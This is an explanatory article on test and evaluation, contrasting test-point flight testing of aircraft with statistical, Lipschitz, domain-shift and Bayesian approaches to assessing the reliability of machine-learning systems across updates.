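# Verifying and validating learning systems, compared with test-point methods built for hardware

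## How test points work, and what a learning system changes

Verification and validation are the two checks that engineers carry out before a machine enters service. In verification, they compare the machine with its specification. If the specification sets a minimum turn rate for a missile, they measure the turn rate. In validation, they check whether the machine does what its users need in the conditions of real use. A missile can meet its whole specification and still be unusable for a crew loading it at night in the rain. Nobody can measure a machine in every condition it will meet, so testers measure it in a limited set of conditions and infer how it will perform in the rest. Testers in aviation and defence have refined this inference since the mid-twentieth century, mostly on hardware such as airframes, engines and munitions.

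A learning system gets its behaviour from machine learning, in which a training procedure fits a model's parameters to data and no engineer writes out the resulting rules. Examples include software that finds vehicles in drone footage and a neural network that flies a fighter. Testers would like to measure these systems in a few conditions and infer how they behave in all the others, as they do with an airframe. Whether they can depends on what makes that inference sound for an airframe.

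### From development to fielding

The US Air Force has traditionally split testing into two phases, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023; DAF is the Department of the Air Force). Developmental testing, which is mostly verification, runs throughout a system's acquisition. It covers components, subsystems and the fit of hardware with software, and checks whether the system meets its technical specification and contract. At the most basic level, it checks whether the system is safe to fly. Operational testing follows and is closer to validation. Representative personnel use the system in conditions as near to combat as testers can arrange, and the testers measure whether the mission gets done.

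An article that fails developmental testing goes back to the designers, and one that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. Once an article passes both, the Air Force fields it and declares "initial operating capability" when an ordinary unit can use it effectively. "Full operational capability" may come several years later, when the system has shown it can perform all its intended missions. Testing and development then stop.

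For an aircraft, that is a sensible place to stop. The committee says the sequence has worked well for most weapon systems for about seventy years, but flatly states that it fails for AI. This is expert judgement, not a measured result, but the reasons for it become clear from the unit testers use to build both phases.

### Where a test point comes from

A test point is a condition fixed in advance, such as a combination of speed, altitude and manoeuvre. Testers compare measured behaviour at that point with a prediction or a requirement. They fly a particular aircraft, called the test article, and clear it for a range of conditions, called its operating envelope. According to *Data-Driven Aerospace Engineering* (2020), engineers first choose the critical or corner points of the envelope, then add evenly spaced points through the interior. The pilot receives these points on a test card, in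 a sequence settled before take-off.

Why a point, and why flown so exactly? Harp, Ott and colleagues (2025), in *A Data-Based Architecture for Flight Test without Test Points*, trace the practice to the models behind it. Engineers build a model of the aircraft and run it to get a prediction, and every run needs definite inputs. The pilot then has to reproduce those inputs in the air, because otherwise the prediction and the measurement concern different conditions and comparing them means little. Hence the "databand", a tolerance around each input. If the pilot drifts outside it, the team throws the data away and flies the point again. If measurement and prediction agree inside it, the model holds at that point; if they disagree, the engineers correct the model. (Flight testers call this "validating the model", a narrower sense of the word than validating an aircraft for its users.)

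Test points produce a series of what Harp and colleagues call spot-checks, meaning inspections that are very local, however thorough. On their account, even measuring take-off distance is a spot-check, because the figures go into a chart, which is a model that pilots use to predict the distance on another day.

The method requires a lot of flying. In one major Air Force programme, the structures discipline alone required 2,199 test points, and crews flew 13,500 manoeuvres to complete them, about six per point.

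### Clearing a region from six measurements

Take an aircraft in steady flight whose pilot jerks the stick back and forward once. The nose bobs and settles. This quick pitching motion is the "short period", and testers want to know how fast it dies away. In its simplest form, which Harp and colleagues derive from the equations of motion, the angle of attack $\alpha$ (the angle at which the wing meets the air) obeys

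$$\ddot\alpha = M_\alpha\,\alpha + M_{\dot\alpha}\,\dot\alpha + M_{\delta_e}\,\delta_e ,$$

where $\delta_e$ is the deflection of the elevator. $M_\alpha$ acts like a spring that pulls the nose back and $M_{\dot\alpha}$ like a shock absorber; both are negative in a stable aircraft. Matching this to the standard equation of a damped oscillation gives the frequency $\omega$ and the damping ratio $\zeta$:

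$$\omega = \sqrt{-M_\alpha}, \qquad \zeta = \frac{-M_{\dot\alpha}}{2\sqrt{-M_\alpha}} .$$

With $\zeta = 0$ the nose would bob for ever. At 0.35 each swing is about a tenth the size of the one before.

Physics also determines how $\zeta$ changes with flight condition. As long as the aerodynamic coefficients stay constant, the spring term is proportional to air density times speed squared, and the absorber term is proportional to density times speed. Speed cancels out of $\zeta$, which therefore varies only with the square root of density.

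In an invented example, the requirement is a damping ratio of at least 0.30 between 250 and 400 knots and between 10,000 and 30,000 feet. The model predicts 0.50 at 10,000 feet and 0.36 at 30,000 feet, because the air there is about half as dense. The pilot flies the manoeuvre at three speeds at each of these altitudes. The measured ratios are 0.49, 0.51 and 0.50 at 10,000 feet, and 0.35, 0.36 and 0.37 at 30,000 feet. The engineers clear the whole range of speeds and altitudes, including 290 knots at 22,000 feet, where nobody has flown the manoeuvre.

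Six numbers justify that only because they agree with a model that also covers the interior and has no dip in the middle. The same physics gives an engineer reason to put more points near the speed of sound, where the coefficients stop being constant. On the T-38, a two-seat jet trainer, Harp and colleagues needed separate damping curves for Mach 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.08.

### What the method takes for granted

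The clearance rests on four assumptions: the article stays the same, repeated trials agree, behaviour varies smoothly between the points, and the testers know the conditions of use. (*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) divides the ground more finely and counts eight.)

Hardware can stay the same for a very long time. Harp and colleagues compared their measurements of the T-38C with figures from sources including a 1961 Air Force report on the T-38A, and they expected no significant difference in the short-period motion. The one change was that the T-38C has no pitch damper, so they used the report's damper-off figures. The change was documented, and they knew which measurements it affected.

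Repeated trials never agree exactly. The historical figures for the T-38's short-period frequency differ by as much as 25.6% at high dynamic pressure (half the air density times speed squared, a measure of how hard the air pushes). Some of that scatter may come from the position of the centre of gravity, for which nobody had standardised the data. As long as results scatter around a stable value, testers can narrow the estimate with more trials and use statistics to work out how many they need. A trained network with fixed parameters normally returns the same output for the same input, unless its designers add randomness, as they do in most language models. But outside a laboratory the input never repeats exactly, and a slight initial difference can lead a controller that chooses among manoeuvres to take a different course of action.

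The example relied on physics mainly to justify assuming smoothness. According to a text from the research and engineering office of the US Department of Defense, testing can cover a system with very many possible states only if someone can describe its performance envelope, which then permits interpolation between test points and extrapolation beyond them. Machine learning has no underlying theory that would supply this description. It is also less clear what lies "between" two test points when the inputs are images. Harp and colleagues describe the state of their aircraft with eight numbers, including Mach number, pitch rate and angle of attack, and a condition halfway between two others is another flyable condition. A modest black-and-white camera image of 640 by 480 pixels has 307,200 numbers, and the average of two photographs of trucks is not a photograph of a truck. Testers also cannot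 assume that a learning system will behave alike on similar inputs. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), a companion chapter by the same committee, rates deep-learning models at least as fragile as older computer vision when an adversary deliberately corrupts the data.

An aircraft carries instruments that show when it is leaving its envelope. A learned model is similarly limited by its training data, and the same chapter sets out two requirements for that data. It would have to be sound, meaning that every sample is a legitimate example of what the system may encounter, and complete, meaning that the samples cover everything it may encounter. Completeness is much harder to achieve, because rare events are difficult to collect and events that have not happened yet can enter the data only through simulation. The committee treats it as certain that a deployed model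 will encounter conditions its training data did not represent. Usually no cockpit instrument shows when this happens, because no sensor measures whether, for example, a kind of vehicle was absent from the training images.

### Three kinds of change

Talk of AI that "changes" often runs together three situations, and they leave the original test evidence in very different states.

Developers fix a frozen model's parameters at release and change them only through a declared update. Between updates the parameters do not wear out as an airframe does, but the model's surroundings can change. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it meets in use. Drift is a change over time in a system's performance or behaviour, whether caused by a change in the surroundings or in the system itself. Shift often causes drift, but it can also be present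 from the first day of use, as when a system trained in simulation moves to real flight. In December 2022, algorithms that had learned to fly simulated F-16s took control of a real one, the modified X-62A. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), published by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, reports that the teams met no major problems but found some differences from the simulated results. In all such cases the old test results remain true of the conditions tested, but those conditions may not match the conditions of use.

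The usual remedy is to update the model periodically, but each version is then a new test article. Operators monitor the model's performance, collect examples of its failures, retrain it, evaluate the result and release it again. The National Academies committee expects this cycle to continue for as long as the model is in use, and asks for each new version to be evaluated under both the old conditions and the new ones. Retraining can change every parameter at once, so engineers cannot isolate the part that changed and keep the test results for the rest, as Harp and colleagues could with the missing pitch damper. Because someone declares each update, however, testers know when to test again. The Department of Defense (2025), in its guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems, asks for evaluation from the start of development onward. Testers may not be able to keep pace. *The DoD's Software Revolution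 and Its Testing Dilemma* argues that the Pentagon can field software-enabled capabilities faster than anyone can objectively assess them.

With in-service learning, the system's parameters or stored memory change while it is in use, without any declared update. The National Academies committee lists continuous learning among the common ways of coping with incomplete training data, and in the same passage calls it "particularly vexing" for testers, whose test article keeps changing. A test result describes the system as it was when tested, and within days there may be no copy left of the version that passed.

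A system that learns in service has no fixed configuration to test, but a frozen model does not change between releases, and its testing problems have other causes. The Pentagon's research and engineering office does not distinguish between the two when it writes that machine-learning systems are designed to evolve continuously and that fixed test configurations are therefore outdated.

### Opacity

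One of those troubles is unrelated to change. Engineers know how a metal part fails under repeated load. A crack opens and grows at a rate that depends on the load and the crack's length, and an inspector with the right instrument can find it before it becomes critical. The National Academies committee credits decades of testing and operational use with a broad understanding of how hardware and conventional software can fail, what signs a fault gives and what to do about it.

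The aerodynamic model that Harp and colleagues start from is legible on paper in the same way. It has forty parameters. One of them multiplies the angle of attack in the formula for the pitching moment, and it acts like the spring in the worked example. If its sign is reversed, a disturbed nose swings further away instead of returning. A vision network may have many millions of parameters. Anyone with the file can read each one, but none corresponds to a wheel or a gun barrel in the way that the aerodynamic coefficient corresponds to stiffness in pitch. Opacity means that people can inspect every parameter and still can't understand from them how the network produces an output.

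Testers find a learning system's failures harder to investigate. If damping had come back as 0.25 at 400 knots and 30,000 feet, the engineers would have suspected an effect of high Mach number and known which neighbouring points to fly next. When a learning system misreads an image, testers have no similar clue to the cause or to what they should test next. The difference is one of degree, since physical understanding is approximate too. Harp and colleagues even call the short period a mathematical metaphor for something far more complicated. But engineers know which simplifications the metaphor involves, so they have some idea where it will be inaccurate.

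### Flight test without test points

Having blamed databands for the waste in flight testing, Harp and colleagues propose to do away with them. Their pilot flies whatever conditions the sortie brings, and every reading goes to correct a model of the aircraft, in principle within minutes of each manoeuvre. For the correction they use Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that starts from a guess about an unknown function and revises it with data. Let $m$ be the guess, $X$ the conditions flown so far, $\mathbf{y}$ the measurements there and $\nu$ the variance of the measurement noise. At a new condition $x$ the prediction and its variance are

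$$\mu(x) = m(x) + \mathbf{k}^\top(\mathbf{K}+\nu\mathbf{I})^{-1}\big(\mathbf{y}-m(X)\big), \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^\top(\mathbf{K}+\nu\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k} .$$

The kernel $k$ is a function that sets how strongly a measurement in one condition affects the prediction in another. The vector $\mathbf{k}$ contains its values between $x$ and the flown conditions, and the matrix $\mathbf{K}$ contains its values among the flown conditions. The prediction at $x$ starts with the guess and corrects it using the guess's errors at the flown conditions, weighted by how closely the kernel relates the conditions.

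They tested the method on a single T-38C sortie and chose difficult conditions. The initial guess was the aerodynamics of the A-7E, a larger attack aircraft with different handling. The manoeuvre was a gentle rollercoaster between zero and two g, far slower than the sharp inputs that testers normally use to excite the short period. The method used about five minutes of this data to produce continuous curves of frequency and damping against dynamic pressure, which the team compared with four sets of historical measurements. The error columns below give the largest error of the new prediction, and the spread columns give the largest disagreement among the historical measurements.

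| Dynamic pressure | Frequency: error | Frequency: spread | Damping: error | Damping: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (about 515 lb/ft²) | 30.2% | 25.6% | 26.3% | 15.8% |
| Moderate (about 340 lb/ft²) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 11.8% | 8.8% |
| Low (about 165 lb/ft²) | 14.3% | 19.0% | 8.6% | 11.4% |

Harp and colleagues summarise this as frequency "to within 5%" and damping "to within 11%" of the error internal to the record. Those figures are the differences between the columns, and reading them as the prediction's error would be badly misleading at high dynamic pressure. In three of the six comparisons, the new method's error was larger than the old data's internal error. The result is still impressive, given that the method used five minutes of unsuitable manoeuvres and started from a model of a different aeroplane.

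They present the method as a proof of concept and do not recommend its mathematics for a real programme. They built the models after landing because the aircraft recorded its data and did not transmit them, although a minute of flying took only about a second to process. They also suggest that the programme with the 13,500 manoeuvres could have taken one year instead of six, which assumes that every manoeuvre would have been usable and that all took equally long. A pilot without databands must still work outward from safe conditions to riskier ones. A companion paper, *Physics-informed Gaussian Processes for Safe Envelope Expansion* (Harp, Ott and colleagues, 2025), applies the approach to the pitching moment, again with real T-38 data.

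A follow-up paper, *Real-Time Flight Test Maneuver Selection with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Bostock, Pruitt-Kennett and colleagues, 2026), describes software that recommends the next manoeuvre by weighing how much uncertainty it would remove against the fuel it would burn. In simulated F-16 sorties, eight for each method and all with the same pilot, this approach removed more uncertainty per unit of fuel than a fixed test card did. No real aircraft has yet flown using this method.

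All of this work uses machine learning to test a conventional aircraft, not a learning system. The method drops the databands but keeps the four assumptions. The measurements $\mathbf{y}$ do not appear in the formula for the variance. Once the team has settled the kernel, which assumes smoothness, the stated uncertainty shrinks around every flown condition whether or not the aircraft behaves smoothly there. The method also assumes that the aircraft stays the same. Readings from the first and fifth minutes can go into the same sum only because the T-38 has not changed between them. If the method were applied to a controller that learns in service, it would average over a succession of different systems. A frozen network would not change, but nobody has a wind-tunnel model of it to use as the first guess, or knows which kernel would describe how far a result at one condition applies to others.

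DARPA reported that teams flying neural-network pilots on the X-62A still used test points, many on each sortie, with varied starting conditions and simulated adversaries. Each point fixes how the engagement begins, but the flight conditions after that depend on what the network does, so the testers cannot specify them on the test card.

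## What statistical theory allows a test to predict

If a system completes enough missions without failing, testers can put an upper limit on how often it fails. They don't need to know the physics or what is inside the system, which makes the method attractive for an opaque network.

### What a run of clean missions supports

Suppose a system fails on each mission with the same unknown probability $p$, and the outcome of one mission has no bearing on the next. The chance of $n$ clean missions in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

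$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean missions the limit is 0.99%, or about 1%.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" here means that a record this clean would occur at most one time in twenty if the true failure probability were above the limit. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the system is below the limit, because calculating that chance also requires a judgement, made before the test, of how reliable the system is.

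The derivation doesn't require smoothness or a model of the system's internals, so a neural network and a bomb-release latch with the same test record get the same limit. The limit holds only if the system stays the same and the test missions resemble future ones.

Now suppose the developers update the system three times during the trial, so that each of four versions flies 75 missions, all without failure. The limit for the current version rests on only its own 75 missions and is $1 - 0.05^{1/75}$, or 3.9%. Together, the 300 missions still show, at the same confidence, that the failure probability averaged over the four versions is below about 1%. But the average could be that low even if the current version had a failure probability of nearly 4%, provided the other three had a failure probability of zero.

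A tester can easily misread such a record. Suppose the first three versions fail once in a thousand missions and the last update raises the rate to 3%. The chance that all 300 missions succeed is still about 8%, and a tester who pools them will then report a limit of 1% on the failure rate, when the current version's rate is three times that. If a system learns after every mission, $n$ is 1 for each version and the limit on the current one is 95%.

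The trials may also not be independent. Thirty sorties on each of ten days, in the same weather over the same ground, are not 300 separate trials. If missions came in batches of ten that always succeeded or failed together, 300 missions would count as 30, and the limit would be 9.5%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that assessors can drop the independence assumption if they include their doubts about it in the calculation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies similar reasoning to driverless cars. It also rules out the common shortcut of giving some weight to the possibility that the system has no faults. Assessors may do this for a simple protection system, but nobody can expect driving software built on machine learning to be free of faults.

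### Failure rates too low to test

The rule of three requires impractically long tests when the tolerable failure rate is very small. Civil airliners are usually required to have fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

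Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testing would take to demonstrate a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour flight. That probability implies a mean time to failure of about $10^{10}$ hours, so testers who ran a single copy until it first failed should expect to wait 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, they should expect to wait 114 years.

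Copies of software cost little, and a network can process stored images faster than a camera supplies them. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing at ten inputs a second. Flight control gains nothing from testing at this rate, because it already takes ten or more inputs a second in normal use. Butler and Finelli add that testers must also determine whether each output was right. For a vision network, this requires correctly labelled images that were not used in training and that match the conditions of use, and these are usually much scarcer than computer time.

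Littlewood and Strigini reach the same place from a Bayesian direction, in which probability expresses an observer's degree of belief. For an observer who starts with no opinion and sees $t_0$ hours without failure, the chance of surviving a further $t$ hours is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After a thousand hours without failure, a system therefore has even odds of running another thousand without failure. An observer who wants even odds of a billion hours before the first failure must already have watched a billion failure-free hours, unless they began with a strong prior belief in the system's reliability. In one example, an observer who wants a median life of a million hours but will test for only a thousand must essentially believe in the million hours before the test begins.

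In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the classical calculation to driverless cars. American drivers had a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Zhao and colleagues report that demonstrating a rate this low at 95% confidence takes 275 million miles without a death, which follows from the rule of three. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. Supporting a claim that the cars' rate is 20% lower than the human one would take about 5 billion miles, allowing for deaths along the way. A large commercial fleet can cover such distances much sooner, but its developers will update the software in that time, so the miles will be spread over several versions.

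Reliability growth models try to use a program's improvement during debugging as evidence. They fit a curve to the failures seen as programmers find and fix faults, then extend it to predict the reliability of the repaired program. The returns from testing diminish because the big faults appear early and the rest rarely cause failures. In data that Butler and Finelli analysed, removing five faults cut one program's failure probability from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input. On the fitted curve, programmers would have to remove 23 faults before the program met the airliner-style requirement, and finding the last of them would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, where nearly twelve times as much testing increased the mean time to failure less than fourfold.

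These models mostly assume that repairs work. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can do unlimited harm, and that running the repaired program for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the repair. Retraining a learning system on examples of past failures is the equivalent of a repair, but it can alter every parameter.

Redundancy is the other classic way around the problem. If three programs each fail once in a million inputs, and fail independently, a majority vote among them would fail about three times in $10^{12}$ inputs. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident errors than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure on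 an input makes another's more likely. There is even less reason to assume that networks trained on the same images fail independently.

Testing of a practical length can't show that a system meets such a target, though this doesn't mean the system is unsafe. It can show that a system meets a more modest one. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s allowed assessors to assume a failure rate no lower than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 demands without a failure.

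### Why hardware needs so few test points

Aircraft meet severe requirements after a few thousand test points because engineers add knowledge of how the article behaves between them. Take ten factors, such as speed, altitude and fuel load, and test each at ten levels. There are $10^{10}$ combinations, and at one a minute a team would finish in 19,000 years. If the response is smooth, a second-order model may describe it well enough:

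$$y = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{10}\beta_i x_i + \sum_{i=1}^{10}\beta_{ii}x_i^2 + \sum_{i<j}\beta_{ij}x_i x_j + \text{noise}.$$

The model has one constant, ten slopes, ten curvatures and 45 terms for pairs of factors that act together. That makes 66 unknown coefficients, so 66 well-chosen runs can determine them, and a few more will average out the noise.

Engineers choose those runs using design of experiments. One standard plan for ten factors uses about 150 runs. Most combine high and low settings, some test one factor at a time, and several repeat the centre point to measure the noise. If the fitted surface misses the data by more than the noise can explain, the engineers know that the response is not quadratic and can add runs or divide the envelope. The runs will miss a narrow dip that falls between them, so the engineers rely on physics to rule out such a dip.

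A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, so a test at one load covers lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software does not allow this inference, because its failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events and seldom from too much of some identifiable stress. For example, a program that handles ten messages may still crash on nine.

For a learning system, this objection is only partly right. The share of vehicles that a detector finds, averaged over many images, may well decline smoothly as haze thickens or altitude increases, and a designed experiment can map that decline with few tests. But the averages won't reveal failures confined to a narrow combination of conditions, such as one paint scheme at one sun angle.

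Researchers have therefore also studied coverage. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), a Pentagon-funded programme at the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, lists work on design of experiments and on combinatorial coverage, which measures how many combinations of factor levels a test set contains. Ten factors with ten levels each give 4,500 pairs of levels. Each test contains 45 pairs, so covering them all takes at least 100 tests. Covering every pair ensures that haze is tested with low sun, but it does not ensure that the two are tested together with a camouflage net. It also includes only the factors that testers listed.

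### A limit on the rate of change

A weaker assumption than a quadratic surface would also do. Suppose that the output $f$ can't change faster than some constant $L$ times the distance between two inputs:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert .$$

The smallest such $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. If the output at a test point $x$ meets the requirement with a margin $m$, the output at every input within a distance $m/L$ of $x$ is guaranteed to meet it too.

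In the earlier flight example, the damping ratio had to be at least 0.30, and it was 0.50 at 10,000 feet. If the ratio at a given speed never changes by more than 0.01 per thousand feet, which is a slightly pessimistic assumption for that model, the margin of 0.20 covers a further 20,000 feet. That single measurement is then enough to show that the requirement is met at every altitude up to 30,000 feet at that speed.

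Most neural networks are continuous functions until a final threshold turns their scores into a decision, so they usually have a Lipschitz constant over a bounded range of inputs. Ordinary software is less likely to have one, because its if-then branches can make the output jump. Computing the constant exactly is intractable for large networks. A simple substitute is to bound how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs and multiply the bounds together, but the product can be very large. If each of 20 layers can at most double a distance, the product is $2^{20}$, or about a million. The tester can prove this bound, but the true constant is usually far smaller, because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the direction that the next one stretches most.

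For an image classifier whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), that gives a guaranteed radius of five millionths when the correct class wins by a margin of 5. The smallest change an ordinary camera can record in a single pixel is 1/255, about 800 times larger, so the guarantee covers only the tested image.

Shifting every pixel of a 640 by 480 image by one grey level, which nobody would notice, moves the image a distance of about 2.2. Even with a much better constant, $L = 1$, the guaranteed radius would be only 5. That is enough for faint noise but far too small for a truck seen from the other side. The guarantee is also only that the network's answer stays the same, and that answer remains correct only if the picture still shows a truck.

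### When the conditions of use differ from the test

Distribution shift calls for a different kind of statement, about average error over a new population of inputs. Shai Ben-David and colleagues supplied the best-known one in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). Let $S$ be the conditions of the test, $T$ the conditions of use, and $h$ a classifier that answers yes or no, chosen from a family $\mathcal H$ of classifiers that the training method could have produced. Then

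$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) \;+\; \tfrac12\, d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T) \;+\; \lambda .$$

The left side is the error rate in use, which the tester wants to know. The term $\varepsilon_S(h)$ on the right is the error rate under test conditions, which an ordinary test estimates directly.

The divergence term, $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$, measures how much the two populations differ, based on disagreements between classifiers in this family. Each pair of classifiers has one disagreement rate on inputs from the test conditions and another on inputs from the conditions of use. The term is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. To estimate it, testers need sample inputs from the conditions of use, but the inputs don't need labels.

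The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of errors under the old and new conditions that any single classifier in the family could achieve. It is small if one classifier works well under both. Estimating it requires correct labels from the new conditions, so the original test data and unlabelled inputs from the new conditions are not enough.

Suppose, for example, that a classifier labels trucks as hostile or friendly by type and is wrong 3% of the time. The enemy then captures a stock of friendly trucks and drives them in place of its own, so the correct label is now reversed for 30% of the images. The images look exactly as they did before, so the divergence is zero, and a monitor that compared new images with old would detect nothing unusual. But no rule can label those trucks correctly both before and after the change, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.30, and the classifier's error rises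 to around 30%.

The bound also has the opposite fault of being high for some harmless changes. Large networks can easily learn to tell desert images from forest images, and a family of classifiers that can do so usually contains two that agree on nearly every forest image and disagree on nearly every desert image. The divergence term then approaches 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%, even though the classifier may work well in the desert. The formula is therefore more useful for listing what can go wrong than for estimating error, and measuring how much accuracy a model loses takes experiments.

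### Carrying evidence across an update

Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop and colleagues offer the strongest reply to the 75-mission calculation. They object that it leaves out what assessors know besides the test record. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. When a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the shape of that distribution, and few people can defend the shape they chose.

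Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only one or two beliefs, for example "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this goal". Infinitely many priors fit such a statement, and the method finds the one that gives the most pessimistic conclusion. The resulting confidence is therefore no higher than the posterior confidence that the assessor's full prior would have given.

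Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's question, assuming an engineering goal of a car a hundred times safer than human drivers. The method can require fewer or more miles than RAND's 275 million, depending on the prior confidence that the car meets that goal. With 90% prior confidence, 69 million fatality-free miles are enough to support the claim that the car is as safe as human drivers, while with 10% it takes 476 million.

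For an update, the assessor adds a belief $\phi$ that the new version is no worse than the old. Let $\theta$ be the prior confidence that the old version's failure probability is at or below a goal $\varepsilon$, and let $p$ be the limit to be shown for the new one. After $n_A$ clean missions on the old version and $n_B$ on the new, Zhao and colleagues prove that the confidence in the limit is at least

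$$C = \frac{a}{a+b+c}, \qquad
\begin{aligned}
a &= (\phi+\theta-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B},\\
b &= (1-\theta)(1-p)^{n_A+n_B},\\
c &= (1-\phi)(1-p)^{n_B}.
\end{aligned}$$

(This leaves out the tiny lower bound they set on the failure rate, and it holds when $\phi$ exceeds $1-\theta$.) In $a$, both versions are good. In $b$, both are only just bad enough to miss the limit, and every clean mission is evidence against that. In $c$, the old version was practically perfect and the update made it worse. The number of clean missions the old version flew, $n_A$, does not appear in $c$, so even a large number of them does nothing to rule out a harmful update.

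The table applies the formula to the 75-mission example and gives the guaranteed confidence in the current version for a strong prior and for an even one. The theorem covers one change, so we treat the three earlier versions as a single old system with 225 clean missions, which favors the old evidence. The limit to be shown is a 1% failure rate, and the goal is one failure in 10,000 missions.

| Belief that the updates did no harm ($\phi$) | Confidence with $\theta = 0.9$ | Confidence with $\theta = 0.5$ |
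|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.4% | 95.2% |
| 99% | 98.9% | 94.2% |
| 95% | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| 90% | 93.7% | 84.4% |
| 80% | 87.3% | 71.0% |
| Old missions ignored, same prior placed directly on the current version | 95.0% | 67.8% |

If the assessor is certain that the updates were harmless, all 300 missions count in full. With the strong prior, an assessor who is less than about 92% sure of that does better to ignore the old missions and start again. Zhao and colleagues found the same apparent paradox in their mileage figures. After 69 million clean miles on the old version, an assessor who is 80% sure of the update still needs 170 million more. They explain that starting again assumes direct confidence in the new version, while the calculation across the update makes the weaker assumption that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. In the last row, the prior supplies 90 points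 of the 95% confidence in the first column.

The result therefore depends heavily on how assessors choose $\phi$. When the surroundings change, they can measure the change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, where adverse scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total. They set $\phi$ at 90%, which makes 1,000 clean winter scenarios equivalent to about 120 summer ones. The fall in adverse scenarios makes 90% plausible, but they do not calculate $\phi$ from it. The car's software stays fixed, and they leave software updates to future work.

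After retraining there is no weather record to consult, but a developer might point to a history of harmless updates. According to Littlewood and Strigini, an observer with no prior opinion who has seen a method succeed $n$ times out of $n$ should put its chance of succeeding next time at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Three harmless updates give 80%, which falls in the worst row of the table. Reaching 95% takes 18 harmless updates, and 99% takes 98. The developer would also have to know that each update was harmless, and a few dozen clean missions after each one won't establish that. Even if each update has a 95% chance of being harmless, the chance that at least one of three is harmful can be as high as 15%.

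Even slight doubt that a new system is as reliable as the one it replaces can greatly raise its expected probability of failure. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, show that if the old system is known to fail on 0.1% of demands and the assessor is 99% sure that the replacement is no worse, the replacement's expected failure probability before any tests could be as high as 1.1%. They also warn against using the old system's distribution as the prior for the new one, even when the new one is certainly no worse. If there were a one-in-ten chance that the old system had a fault that struck on half of all demands, ten clean tests would all but rule that fault out. If the new system reduced the fault's frequency to 5% of demands, it would be an improvement, but ten tests would usually miss the fault.

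Freeman and Wach (2023), in *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems*, hypothesise that testers who can see the model, its training data and its design records will need fewer samples. They also propose using results from simulation and cheap prototypes to predict how the fielded system will perform, based on the probability of each field outcome given each earlier result. They tried out the test set-up on football footage and two small drones but did not validate either idea. Estimating those probabilities would itself require field tests.

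The most promising source of prior confidence is a part of the system that the update doesn't change. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify it by established methods. Retraining the driving network doesn't alter that subsystem, but they acknowledge that it may alter the failures the subsystem has to catch, so some doubt remains.

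Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, shows how much that remaining doubt can add to the risk. If 90% of newly certified airliner types have the certified accident probability of $10^{-7}$ per flight but 10% have one of $10^{-2}$, a passenger on a new type accepts a risk of about $10^{-3}$, ten thousand times the certified figure. A well-supported fallback claim, such as "even if the main analysis is wrong, the risk is below $10^{-4}$", limits the early risk, and safe operation then gradually lowers it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a deployment policy based on this idea. The operator starts with little exposure and expands it in stages, as failure-free operation raises the conservative estimate of the probability that the next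 stage will also be failure-free.

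## Experiments on whether a test score carries over

Researchers can measure how much accuracy a model loses in new conditions by scoring it twice, once on the usual test data and once on data from elsewhere. The theoretical bound on error when the data changes often allows almost any loss. The losses in these experiments range from almost nothing to nearly nine-tenths of the score, and they sometimes follow a regular pattern that the bound does not predict.

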